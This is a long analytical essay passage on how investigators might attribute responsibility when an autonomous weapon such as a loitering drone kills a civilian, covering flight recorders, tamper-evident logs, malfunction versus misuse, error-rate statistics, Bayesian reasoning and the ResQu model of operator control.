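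Nobody published such a record in the best-known earlier case. In its 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described how government-aligned forces had hunted retreating soldiers with uncrewed aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. Users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out, although headlines soon announced the first killing by a robot. For this part of the war the panel cited confidential military sources, UN reporting, policy papers, its own analysis and social media commentary, but no system logs.

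Witnesses could hardly have supplied the missing evidence. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes two experts. Zak Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it. Jack McDonald said that the casualties are hard to attribute to any one weapon because the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles. The chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that it attacks autonomously. According to the EurAsian Times, he explained that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack. But STM had earlier advertised the drone's machine learning. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that contractors' boasts about AI are often about as credible as a malign user's denials.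 A log showing whether somebody had pressed the button would have been better evidence than the company's advertising or its denial, at least for the drone it came from.

### Flight recorders for robots

Airliners carry recorders so that investigators don't have to guess what happened. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent, which they called an ethical black box. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct what the robot did and, as far as possible, why.

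In principle, a weapon with such a recorder could leave better evidence than a soldier, who may forget or lie. If the howitzer drone logs ten decisions a second at a hundred bytes each, a forty-minute flight produces 24,000 entries, which take up 2.4 megabytes, about as much as one phone photo. Video takes far more space, but the recorder could keep only the frames in which a score came close to the threshold.

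Preserving the record is a bigger problem, because an airliner's recorder has to survive a crash, whereas a munition's would have to survive the munition's own explosion. Armour strong enough to protect the memory would add weight and expense that a cheap drone can't easily bear. The drone could transmit its log while flying, but its signals might reveal its position, and jamming could block them. Splitting the record is more dependable. Before launch, the ground station stores the mission settings, the software's hash and the name of the person who authorised the flight. If the link allows, the drone adds its scores and one small picture just before it dives. The explosion can't destroy what the ground station stored, so an army has little excuse for not having it.

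Armies will also worry about who can read the record. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the target list because nobody had encrypted it, and later designers will probably encrypt theirs. Encryption protects military secrets, but it may leave the people who collect the wreck with a full record of the attack that only the attacker can read. A neutral body could keep a spare key, though few governments seem likely to agree to that during a war.

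A recorder must also make tampering detectable. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If an officer later changes the harvester's score from 0.83 to 0.97 to make the attack look more reasonable, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the copy in the next one. An officer who controls the whole log could hide the change by rewriting every later entry too, so the unit should send the latest hash to an outside body after each flight. The outside body learns nothing about the mission from the hash, but can use it later to check that nobody has altered the log. This check can't detect false data if somebody set up the recorder to log it from the start.

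### Why a full log may not explain the attack

Even if everything survives and the investigator has the exact picture of the harvester and its score of 0.83, she may be unable to say why the score was so high. The drone's recognition software doesn't score pictures using rules written by an engineer, as conventional software would, so she can't look for a rule that adds points for a long barrel. During training, a computer adjusted millions of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers fitted the labelled photographs. To score a new picture, the program combines the brightness of each pixel with these weights in a very long series of sums. The investigator can print out every sum, but the printout won't identify which of them, if any, correspond to a gun barrel.

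This limits what anyone can learn from readable code like that in Zaporizhzhia. The words "propane tank" in a list of targets show that the developers wanted the drone to find propane tanks, but not what else the drone would mistake for one.

The investigator can learn more by experiment. She runs the same picture through the same version and gets 0.83 again, which suggests that she has the right software. Then she paints out the unloading pipe, and the score falls to 0.31. This is good evidence that the pipe caused the match, and she can obtain it without understanding the software's weights. She should repeat the test on many pictures and remove the pipe in several ways, because the editing itself may change the score. Kallenborn cites a study in which changing one pixel led such systems to radically different conclusions. A replay may also give a different result when the original score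 was close to the threshold. If that score had been 0.801, small rounding differences on another computer might bring it below the threshold, and the drone would not fire in the replay.

Some tools produce a heat map highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. These maps are persuasive, so they could mislead investigators. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods by scrambling the weights of image-recognition networks. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps can't have depended much on what the networks had learned.

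UNIDIR says more broadly that even examining a weapon's insides won't always reveal what it can and cannot do. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. How much explanation is sufficient depends on its purpose. Knowing that unloading pipes raise the score is enough to ground the drone until the harvest is over. To decide whether the programmers should have foreseen the problem, the investigator needs the training photographs, the test results and the programmers' emails. These ordinary documents may be more useful for that purpose than the weights.

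### When the force under investigation holds the data

Most of this material belongs to the army or the manufacturer, and both may have something to lose. The manufacturer may be the only party able to decode the log, and it would prefer to find that the operator made a mistake. The army may prefer to find a technical fault, which would not embarrass its personnel. Both might be happy to blame enemy jamming. The inquiry can go wrong even if nobody forges anything, because whoever holds the data can decide which parts of it are relevant.

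When the UN Panel of Experts on Libya investigated arms supplies, its requests for shipping documents usually went unanswered or produced very little. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, was one of three states that either did not reply to the panel's enquiries or left out the details. Some of the documents that the panel did obtain were false. For one cargo flight from Abu Dhabi in January 2020, the air waybill named a charitable foundation as the receiver, but the cargo manifest named a unit of the United Arab Emirates' armed forces.

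The panel exposed the false papers by comparing two records of the same flight, and the same method works for a drone. A forged mission file would have to agree with the operator's tablet, the radio log, the battery records and any videos villagers took on their phones. Forging all of these is harder than forging one, particularly if different organisations hold them. Somebody outside the unit's chain of command should therefore copy the data within hours. The final report should also list everything the inquiry requested but did not receive, so that readers can judge how much the army withheld.

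### Safety inquiries and disciplinary inquiries

Investigators need testimony from the people who were there as well as records, and what those people say depends on what might happen to them. Suppose the mechanic signed for version 4.1 without checking that it had installed. If he admits this on the first day, the army can check all its drones by evening. But he may keep quiet if he expects the admission to end his career, while forty other drones fly with the old version.

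Civil aviation separates safety investigations from blame. Under international rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The US Air Force makes a similar separation with two boards. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service may not use what they say under that promise to discipline them. A separate accident board takes its own testimony without such a promise and produces a public report. Both boards can use the wreckage and recorded data, which the promise of confidentiality does not cover.

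The two kinds of inquiry also need different amounts of proof. A safety board can recommend grounding the drones because an installation fault is likely, but a disciplinary inquiry has to establish that this mechanic broke a rule he knew or should have known. He is also entitled to defend himself.

When testimony is protected, the farmer's family may never hear the most candid account of his death, and a commander with something to hide might call a crime a safety matter. Rules for accidents are also hard to apply when a weapon attacks the wrong person in combat, since the army has to decide whether to treat the attack as an accident before it knows what happened. Opening both inquiries at once, with separate interviewers, is safer.

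Deciding what the safety team may pass on is harder. If it tells the disciplinary team where to look, the promise to the mechanic protects him little, but if it keeps quiet, a serious offence may go unpunished. Good physical evidence makes the choice easier. The other drones that the mechanic serviced still have version 4.0 in memory, and the disciplinary team can find it there without knowing what he told the safety board.

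## Telling malfunction from misuse

After copying the records and interviewing the witnesses, the investigator has to classify the cause of the farmer's death. Officials may already have called the killing a failure or an unintended engagement.

### What "failure" and "unintended engagement" mean

The Department of Defense's directive defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and it counts human error as well as malfunctions among the causes. By this definition, an operator who types the wrong coordinates into a drone that works perfectly has caused a failure of the weapon system. Engineers have also caused one if their drone follows its design exactly and attacks a harvester, since nobody intended that.

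An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". It includes collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property around a target) that exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The farmer's death was an unintended engagement whatever caused it. The commander who burned the relief lorries outside the besieged town committed a crime, but his attacks were intended because he meant to hit every lorry.

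Definitions this broad make sense in a policy meant to prevent wrong attacks of every kind, but they do not help an investigator decide who should answer for a particular one.

### Six questions

She can get further by asking six questions in order. She should answer all of them, even if an early answer looks conclusive, because a later one may change it.

| Question | Answer that points to a cause | Class |
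|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the weapon meet its specification? | No, though people used it inside its envelope | Malfunction |
| 2. Did people use it inside its envelope and for a lawful purpose? | No | Misuse |
| 3. Was the specification sound? | No | Design fault |
| 4. Had officials accepted errors of this kind, at this rate? | Yes | Within-tolerance error |
| 5. Did an enemy interfere? | Yes | Enemy action, often alongside another class |
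| 6. Did people and machine misread each other? | Yes | Usually a design fault in the controls, sometimes misuse |

If the makers don't guarantee a drone below minus ten degrees and its battery dies at minus thirty, the drone has not malfunctioned, because it was outside its envelope. But a trivial breach of the envelope shouldn't hide a real fault. Suppose a corroded connector sends a drone out of its search box the day after the operator's certificate expired. Strictly, the flight was outside the envelope, but the expired certificate didn't cause the drone to leave the box. The investigator should record the connector fault as a malfunction and the expired certificate as a separate breach.

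Sometimes it is unclear whether a weapon was used within its authorised limits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. American policy counts the formation as a target that a person has selected, but it does not make clear whether the drones may then pursue the tanks one by one. If they do, and hit a bus, the commander can argue that she authorised attacks on those tanks wherever they went, while her accuser can argue that she authorised an attack on a formation that no longer existed. An investigator can't confidently call this misuse, and the people who wrote the rule bear some responsibility.

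A unit can also misuse a weapon by running it in a mode the unit isn't approved to use. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack. If a unit approved only for semi-autonomous use let such a drone attack without asking, the unit would be misusing it even if the drone worked perfectly.

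A precise specification can still be unsound. If tests had shown that the howitzer drone usually dives within thirty seconds of finding a target, its sixty-second limit on flying without a signal would do little to protect anyone. Most specifications look foolish after a death, so the investigator should compare the specification with what a competent reviewer would have written using the information available at the time.

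If officials accepted that the drone would attack one harvester in 20, they did not also accept that it would attack one in five, or that it would attack school buses, however rarely.

An inquiry can rarely stop at finding enemy interference, because armies expect it. If the specification required the drone to land when jammed and it flew on, it malfunctioned. If the specification did not cover jamming, that is probably a design fault. A commander who knew about a jammer and launched the drone outside its operating envelope misused it. The enemy's actions explain most of what happened only when the trick was new and hard to foresee.

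Sabotage is harder to rule out than jamming. An engineer might testify that he has read the drone's code and found nothing hidden in it, but Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) prove in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* that no algorithm can always determine whether a given instruction in a program will ever run. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no checker can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, making the checker wrong. A saboteur could make a harmful instruction run only if some other piece of code stops, and checking whether the instruction will run would then be just as hard.

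The proof concerns programs in general, but engineers can check many particular programs completely, especially short ones. The proof is a good reason to demand simple code in weapons and to treat the claim "we inspected the software" as weaker evidence than it seems.

People and machines can also respond wrongly to each other when both are working properly. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that accidents have happened with autopilots that functioned correctly, because pilots were distracted or misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. The danger is greatest when a machine acts without a new instruction, its users don't understand how it behaves in different situations, and it gives little indication of what it will do next.

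Suppose the howitzer drone's operator sees a harvester and presses a button marked HOLD, expecting the drone to hold its fire, but in the software the button means "hold the current target". The directive requires clear controls, so this looks like a design fault. If his course had drilled him on the button every week, the blame might shift towards him.

Some killings fit none of the six answers. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the author leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Nothing in his account suggests that a weapon broke or that anyone misused one. A commander could launch an autonomous weapon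 on equally mistaken information. The investigator would then have to examine the intelligence and the commander's judgement, because she would not find the mistake in the drone's specification or envelope.

### Several causes of one death

The same death can have more than one explanation. Suppose the mechanic left version 4.0 on the drone that killed the farmer, although the envelope covers only version 4.1. Suppose also that the commander followed the rule on traffic counts, but the rule let her rely on a Sunday count for a Monday flight. Finally, suppose an enemy jammer cut the link before the operator's abort command reached the drone.

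Flying version 4.0 was misuse, though the operator didn't know about it. The rule on counts was a fault in the envelope, and the jamming was enemy action. The drone behaved as version 4.0 normally would.

To find out which of these causes mattered, the investigator should ask, for each one, whether the farmer would have lived without it. Suppose version 4.0 attacks one harvester in 10 and version 4.1 attacks one in 20. If version 4.1 attacks only harvesters that version 4.0 would also attack, there is an even chance that it would have attacked this one. She can get a better answer by running the recorded picture through version 4.1. If the harvester scores 0.62, well below the attack threshold of 0.80, the farmer would probably have lived had the right software been installed. If it scores 0.85, the mechanic still signed for work he hadn't done, but that doesn't explain the death.

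The farmer would also have survived if the abort command had arrived. The wrong version and the jammer may therefore each have been necessary for his death, so it makes little sense to give them percentages that add up to 100. The Zaporizhzhia strike may also have had more than one cause, since the drone apparently failed to clear a building on its way to a petrol station that someone had chosen to attack.

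### Tolerance levels

If the howitzer drone was running the right software, and the farmer's death was one of the errors that officials had accepted, it is less clear who deserves blame. Simpson and Müller (2015) answer this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* by comparing weapons with bridges.

An engineer has to build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, called its tolerance level, which might be loads of up to five tons at temperatures between minus 20 and 50 degrees. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses because the river rises to a height expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, since a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

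Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for a weapon in the same way. Public authorities must set the tolerance level and test whether the weapon meets it. Engineers must build the weapon to that level, and commanders must use it within its limits. If everyone does this and the weapon still attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame for the civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller say that such deaths fall "outside" the tolerance level, because the level marks how much reliability the makers owe. This is confusing, since an official approving the weapon would call the same errors within tolerance.

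An army might still owe the farmer's family money even if nobody in it did anything wrong. This follows the reasoning of an example from Simpson and Müller, in which a drug company knows its malaria pill makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may be right to sell the pill and still owe those patients compensation.

An army can still be blamed if the error rate it accepts is too high. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technologically feasible. Suppose soldiers with artillery would wrongly kill three civilians for every 100 enemy fighters they attack. A drone that wrongly kills one passes the first test, but it fails the second if an available camera would have halved its errors. In that case, the officials who approved the drone without the camera deserve blame.

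One objection is that the drone protects the army's own soldiers while the farmer, who never agreed to this, bears the risk. Simpson and Müller illustrate the objection by imagining the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only Toads had cars. The Moles and Rats would get nothing from the cars except the chance of being run over, so someone should take the blame for every accident.

Simpson and Müller reply that the farmer does benefit if the drone replaces something worse. Similarly, a new dam might burst and drown villagers below it, but they are better off if the river used to drown more of them. The reply holds if the army would otherwise have attacked the same valley with artillery. But if commanders would have left the valley alone because attacking it was too dangerous for their soldiers, the drone has brought the farmer a risk he didn't face before. A fair comparison must include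 the attacks that an army makes only because it has drones. They acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons might make going to war too easy, but treat it as a separate question.

An investigator who finds a within-tolerance error therefore still has to ask whether officials were right to accept that error rate. She also has to check that the weapon kept to the rate, which she can't do from one death. Similarly, if no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate after taking the malaria pill, checking whether the pill meets that standard requires counting hallucinations across many patients.

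### Counting errors over 400 engagements

Suppose officials approved a munition on the understanding that 1% of its engagements would hit the wrong target. After 400 engagements, they should expect about four errors. The actual number will vary by luck, and if the errors are independent of one another, a formula called the Poisson distribution gives a good estimate of how much. The probability of exactly *k* errors is

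e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *k*. This gives a probability of about 0.02 for no errors, 0.07 for one, 0.15 for two, and 0.20 each for three and four. Before rounding, these add up to 0.63, so the probability of five or more errors is about 0.37. A fifth error would be no reason for alarm.

The probability of 12 or more errors is about one in 1,100. If the munition has made 12, then very probably either something has changed since the tests or the rate was never 1%. But the number doesn't show whether the machine changed or the way people used it did. A new software version might recognise lorries less well. Units might have started sending the munition over busier roads, or the enemy might have begun parking its launchers among farm vehicles.

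To find out, the investigator has to compare groups of engagements. Suppose eight of the 12 errors happened in 100 engagements in a farming district in August, where she would expect one error. Engineers had also released a new software version that month. If units in the desert received the same version and made no more errors than before, the software alone probably doesn't explain the errors, and she should look at what was different in the farming district. If the envelope excluded farmland at harvest time, the units misused the munition. If it allowed such flights, the fault lies with the people who wrote or approved the envelope.

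The figure of one in 1,100 depends heavily on the errors being independent. Harvesters often work in groups, so a munition that mistakes one for a target may make the same mistake with its neighbours. If errors always came in threes, an average of four errors would mean an average of one and a third groups. Twelve or more errors would then happen about 5% of the time.

An army that checks every unit separately will also flag some that were only unlucky. Suppose it investigates any unit whose error count had less than a one in 20 chance of arising by luck. If 200 units did nothing unusual, it could still investigate as many as ten of them.

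None of this works unless somebody measured the original error rate properly. In his letter about the American directive, Gallego asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing. Shorter testing could make the accepted error rate a guess, and then nobody could say how many errors are too many.

### Weighing the explanations for one attack

An investigator often has to judge a single attack from incomplete evidence. She can at least make her reasoning visible by using Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising probabilities.

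Suppose a munition hits a civilian lorry beside a main road, and the mission file is lost. The investigator uses earlier incidents to set her priors, the probabilities she gives each explanation at the start: 0.3 for malfunction, 0.5 for misuse and 0.2 for a within-tolerance error. She then estimates how likely a strike beside a main road would be under each explanation. For malfunction she estimates 0.1, because a broken munition could come down almost anywhere and a tenth of the district's land is beside main roads. For a within-tolerance error she estimates 0.3, because these errors happen where there is traffic. For misuse she estimates 0.7, because units that misuse this munition usually do so by sending it where there is too much traffic.

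She multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.03 for malfunction, 0.35 for misuse and 0.06 for a within-tolerance error. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives about 7%, 80% and 14%, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

Misuse looks by far the most likely, but much of that comes from the priors. The same evidence gives quite different answers if she starts elsewhere:

| Priors (malfunction, misuse, within tolerance) | Malfunction | Misuse | Within tolerance |
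|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 7% | 80% | 14% |
| Equal | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 44% | 39% | 17% |

The priors therefore need as much scrutiny as the evidence. If earlier inquiries tended to blame operators without good reason, an investigator who bases her priors on their findings will build the same bias into her probability estimates.

Leaving out an explanation can distort the result even more. Suppose the munition has a design fault that makes it mistake ordinary lorries for targets whenever traffic is heavy. The fault would explain an attack beside a main road just as well as misuse does, so its likelihood is also 0.7. If the investigator splits the original 0.5 evenly between misuse and the design fault, each ends up at about 40%. This halves the probability that the operator misused the munition, without any new evidence.

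The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive. If the investigator suspects that a worn part and a badly drawn search box both contributed, she should list that combination as a separate explanation.

A reliable estimate that misuse was 80% likely might be enough for a safety warning, but if a disciplinary board punished every operator whose case had that probability, about one in five of them would not have misused the weapon.

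### Replaying the recorded inputs

A replay can provide much stronger evidence than a wreck's location. The investigator takes an undamaged drone with the same software and feeds it the pictures, positions and commands that the lost drone recorded. If the undamaged drone also issues a command to attack, a faulty processor in the lost one probably wasn't the cause, and she should look harder at the software's design and at where people sent the drone. If it doesn't in any replay, either something was wrong with the lost drone or the recording is incomplete.

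A replay tests only the parts of the drone that come after the recorder. Suppose a cracked lens made a harvester's unloading pipe look thicker, like a gun barrel. The recording contains the distorted picture, so an undamaged drone replaying it will also attack. The investigator might conclude that the design was bad, although the lens had malfunctioned. False satellite signals from an enemy cause the same problem, because the replay repeats the false position.

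Replaying a whole flight is harder than replaying one picture, since a drone's decisions affect what it sees next. If the test drone turns left where the lost one turned right, the recording has no pictures of what was on the left. Engineers can fill the gap with a simulation, but then the result depends partly on how accurate the simulation is.

The recording may omit conditions that affected the lost drone, such as an overheating processor or the date on its clock. Englert and colleagues mention that some computer viruses, such as Michelangelo, activated only on particular dates. If a saboteur had planted similar code in the drone, replaying an August attack in September might show no sign of it. The investigator should therefore set the clock back and reproduce the temperature where she can.

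A successful replay also doesn't show that the flight was proper. A drone may receive the same picture of a harvester whether the flight followed every rule or broke several. To find misuse, she still needs the envelope, the orders and the traffic count.

### Malfunction as an excuse

A commander accused of killing civilians has reason to say that the weapon malfunctioned. A malfunction would suggest that he did not intend the deaths, and the claim is hard to check because the explosion has usually destroyed the part said to have failed.

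An accepted error rate may give a commander even better cover for a deliberate killing. Suppose he wants a particular journalist dead and sends a munition to the road she drives along every morning. If the army expects four errors in 400 engagements, a fifth attracts little attention, because five or more will happen by chance 37% of the time. The error count can't expose one deliberate killing among several honest mistakes, but the commander's messages or his choice of that road at that hour might.

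An investigator can test a claim of malfunction by asking which part of its specification the weapon failed to meet. Hitting the wrong vehicle is not enough, since weapons that meet their specifications also do that. She can also check what the army did next. If commanders believed a part had failed, they would normally ground the other drones from the same batch and search for the fault. If they flew the whole batch the next morning, either they didn't believe it or they decided to risk another death. A desperate battle might justify that risk, but someone should be able to explain the decision. Repeated malfunctions also weaken the excuse, because a commander who has reported three in a month knows that a fourth is likely.

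Institutions may prefer to blame a junior operator instead. Punishing one sergeant disrupts a war effort much less than grounding hundreds of drones. The evidence also tends to implicate the sergeant. A log can show to the second when he pressed each button, while the decision to accept attacks on one harvester in 20 may be in a two-year-old file with several signatures.

Official language can encourage this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official says that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", and not with the software. This is a reasonable rule against blaming machines, and it includes the operator's superiors, but it doesn't mention the manufacturer. The official also says that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. The directive doesn't require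 that, since it allows autonomous weapons. An investigator who believed the official would assume that the howitzer drone's operator had approved the attack on the farmer.

UNIDIR warns that the people who design and operate such weapons could become "designated scapegoats" for systems they cannot reasonably understand or control. In the rifle platoon, Ramos had authorised his men to fire, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The drone's operator made no such decision about the harvester, so he could not truthfully claim it as his own.

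As a safeguard, the investigator could ask ten certified operators to fly the same mission in a simulator, without telling them how the real one ended. If eight of them press HOLD when they see the harvester, expecting the drone to hold its fire, punishing the man who did so in August will not prevent another death.

### Accidents without a single culprit

Sometimes the investigator finds a chain of small events, none of which would have killed anyone alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means the parts have no slack between them, so trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can stop it.

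His best-known case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators there didn't believe some of their instruments, because the readings didn't fit what they thought the plant could do.

Suppose an army links its armed drones, which hunt howitzers, to unarmed scouts and a planning program. One scout's clock runs two seconds slow, which its specification allows. The planning program therefore counts one moving howitzer as two and sends two armed drones. The first destroys the howitzer. The second finds nothing and widens its search, as its designers intended, until it reaches a field, where it strikes a harvester and kills a farmer. All of this takes less than four minutes, and every part works as specified.

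Safety features can make this worse. A backup adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system, and people may take more risks because they expect it to save them. UNIDIR applies this to using a human supervisor as a backup for an autonomous weapon, since the supervisor may have a very incomplete picture of what the weapon is doing. It also mentions fears that opposing weapons could set each other off, much as automatic trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

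A rival school, high reliability theory, is more hopeful. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. They credit constant training, a preoccupation with what might go wrong, and letting people on the spot respond to surprises. Perrow's side answers that organisations can't train for what they haven't imagined, and that they learn badly from accidents when people deny responsibility or file false reports. The mechanic who signed for version 4.1 is a small example. UNIDIR doubts that even a very careful crew could prevent accidents with an autonomous weapon as it does on an aircraft carrier, because the crew can't see much of what the weapon does.

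Other critics think Perrow's theory explains too little. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that few accidents fit it, and that complexity and coupling are too loosely defined to measure. He also disputed its central example, the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned about the problem, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. On this account, the accident was a fairly ordinary failure to pass on information, and particular people could have prevented it.

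Hopkins's criticism matters for weapons because "the system was too complex" could become as convenient an excuse as "the drone malfunctioned". An investigator shouldn't accept that excuse until she has answered the six questions and looked for ignored warnings. Complexity also poorly explains why a single munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher, since she can trace that error to a set of photographs. Perrow's theory fits networks of weapons, sensors and planning software much better.

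Even there, people decide how tightly to connect the parts. In the invented network, somebody let the planning program launch armed drones without a pause, and somebody let a drone with no target widen its search instead of flying home. Neither person caused the farmer's death alone, and perhaps neither could have predicted it. An inquiry can still ask what they knew about the danger and why they thought the speed was worth it.

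## Judging how much control the operator had

Suppose the investigator has established that the howitzer drone's software mistook the farmer's harvester for a gun. According to the army's report, a sergeant was supervising the flight and had the power to abort it. But an operator can have a screen, a button and formal charge of a weapon and still be unable to change what it does. The investigator has to find out how much the sergeant could have done before anyone blames him.

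### Sight, time, override and orders

If the sergeant's tablet showed clear video of a harvester, he had reason to doubt the drone. If it showed only a red square labelled "howitzer", everything he knew about the vehicle came from the software he was supposed to check. The investigator should look at the tablet outdoors, because video that is clear in an office may be unreadable in sunlight.

She can work out from the logs how long the sergeant had to stop the strike. Suppose the drone chose the harvester 12 seconds before impact. The video reached his tablet two seconds late, an abort command took one second to reach the drone, and the drone could not pull out of its dive in the last three seconds. That left him six seconds to notice the harvester, recognise it, decide and press the button. Operators in a simulator might need four seconds if they know a harvester is coming and nine if they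 don't. Nobody warned the sergeant, so the fair comparison is with the operators who needed nine.

The operator had even six seconds only if he was watching that drone and nothing else. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* imagines a pilot supervising a drone whose software rapidly lists targets, and warns that in the rush the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on the list. Software can also keep an officer rushed for a whole working day. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers how decision-support systems let armies find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. An officer who has to review 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each if he takes no breaks.

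An override has to work in the conditions of the attack, and the operator has to be allowed to use it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a "double bind" in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. The abort button was no use to the sergeant if he needed a captain's permission to press it and the captain took forty seconds to answer the radio.

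The investigator also has to ask what the army had taught the operator about trusting the drone. Operators may learn from their unit not to check every target, even if the manual requires it. Such habits contributed to Patriot missile units shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. In the operator's own unit, the commander may have reprimanded the last person who aborted an attack, in front of the others, because the target turned out to be a real howitzer.

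To stop the weapon after launch, the sergeant needed a clear view, enough time, a working override and permission to use it, all four at the same time. A clear view doesn't make up for a broken radio, so the investigator shouldn't average the answers. But an operator who could do nothing after launch may still have had a good deal of control before it. A sergeant who knowingly drew the search box around a field full of harvesters is responsible for that choice even if the abort button later failed.

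### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to put a number on an operator's influence. Their model measures the operator's causal responsibility for what a system does. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a weapon attacks a proportion *p* of the vehicles it meets, the entropy of the outcome, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A weapon that attacks half the vehicles has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If it attacks only one in 100, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, because an observer can nearly always guess what it will do.

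Now suppose the observer learns everything the automation sensed, concluded and selected. Some uncertainty about the outcome may remain, and Douer and Meyer divide it by the original uncertainty:

human responsibility = H(outcome, given the automation) ÷ H(outcome)

The model assumes that nothing else inside the system is random, so any uncertainty the automation leaves about the outcome must come from the person. The score is 0 if the automation determines every outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

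For example, software examines a stream of vehicles and recommends attacking half of them and holding fire on the rest. An operator makes each final decision and follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. She still attacks half the vehicles, because her departures in the two directions cancel out, so the original uncertainty about her decision is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the recommendation, there is only a 5% chance that she will decide against it. Putting 0.05 into the formula gives 0.29 bits of remaining uncertainty, and dividing by the original 1 bit gives a score of 0.29. If she always followed the software, no uncertainty would remain and she would score 0.

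| How often she follows the software | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| 95% of the time | 0.29 |
| 80% of the time | 0.72 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Never | 0 |

A high score does not prove good judgement, as the bottom two rows show. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin scores 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do. The operator who scored 0.29 would have got the same score whether she overruled the software whenever she saw a harvester or overruled it at random.

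An operator's share in causing an attack doesn't determine how much blame he deserves. An operator whose veto button is disconnected scores 0, and so does one who approves every attack without looking up from his phone. The second deserves much more blame because he could have contributed and didn't.

Douer and Meyer mainly use the model to calculate how a perfectly rational operator would score. In their example, the operator and the software observe different properties of each object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and the operator always makes the final decision. If the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator in distinguishing targets from other objects, she scores below 0.2, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, she scores close to 0. A rational operator would nearly always follow such software, so her presence would change very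 little. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

An operator's score rises if her priorities differ from the designers'. With software three times as sensitive as she is, an operator who shares their priorities scores below 0.1. If the standard of evidence she requires before attacking is more than ten times stricter or looser than theirs, she scores 0.4 to 0.5. An operator who minds killing civilians much more than the designers did will therefore overrule even good software quite often.

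An investigator could use the model to compare an operator's actual score with the score a rational operator would get. If a sergeant had a good enough view to score 0.4 but scored 0 over 300 decisions, he probably wasn't checking. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reports that the model can also predict how much people actually contribute and how responsible they feel.

A more serious weakness is that the score leaves out time. Douer and Meyer find that an operator who must approve each attack can have the same score as one who can only stop it. But the sergeant has only six seconds, and if he needs nine to react, the weapon will kill the farmer unless it requires his approval to fire.

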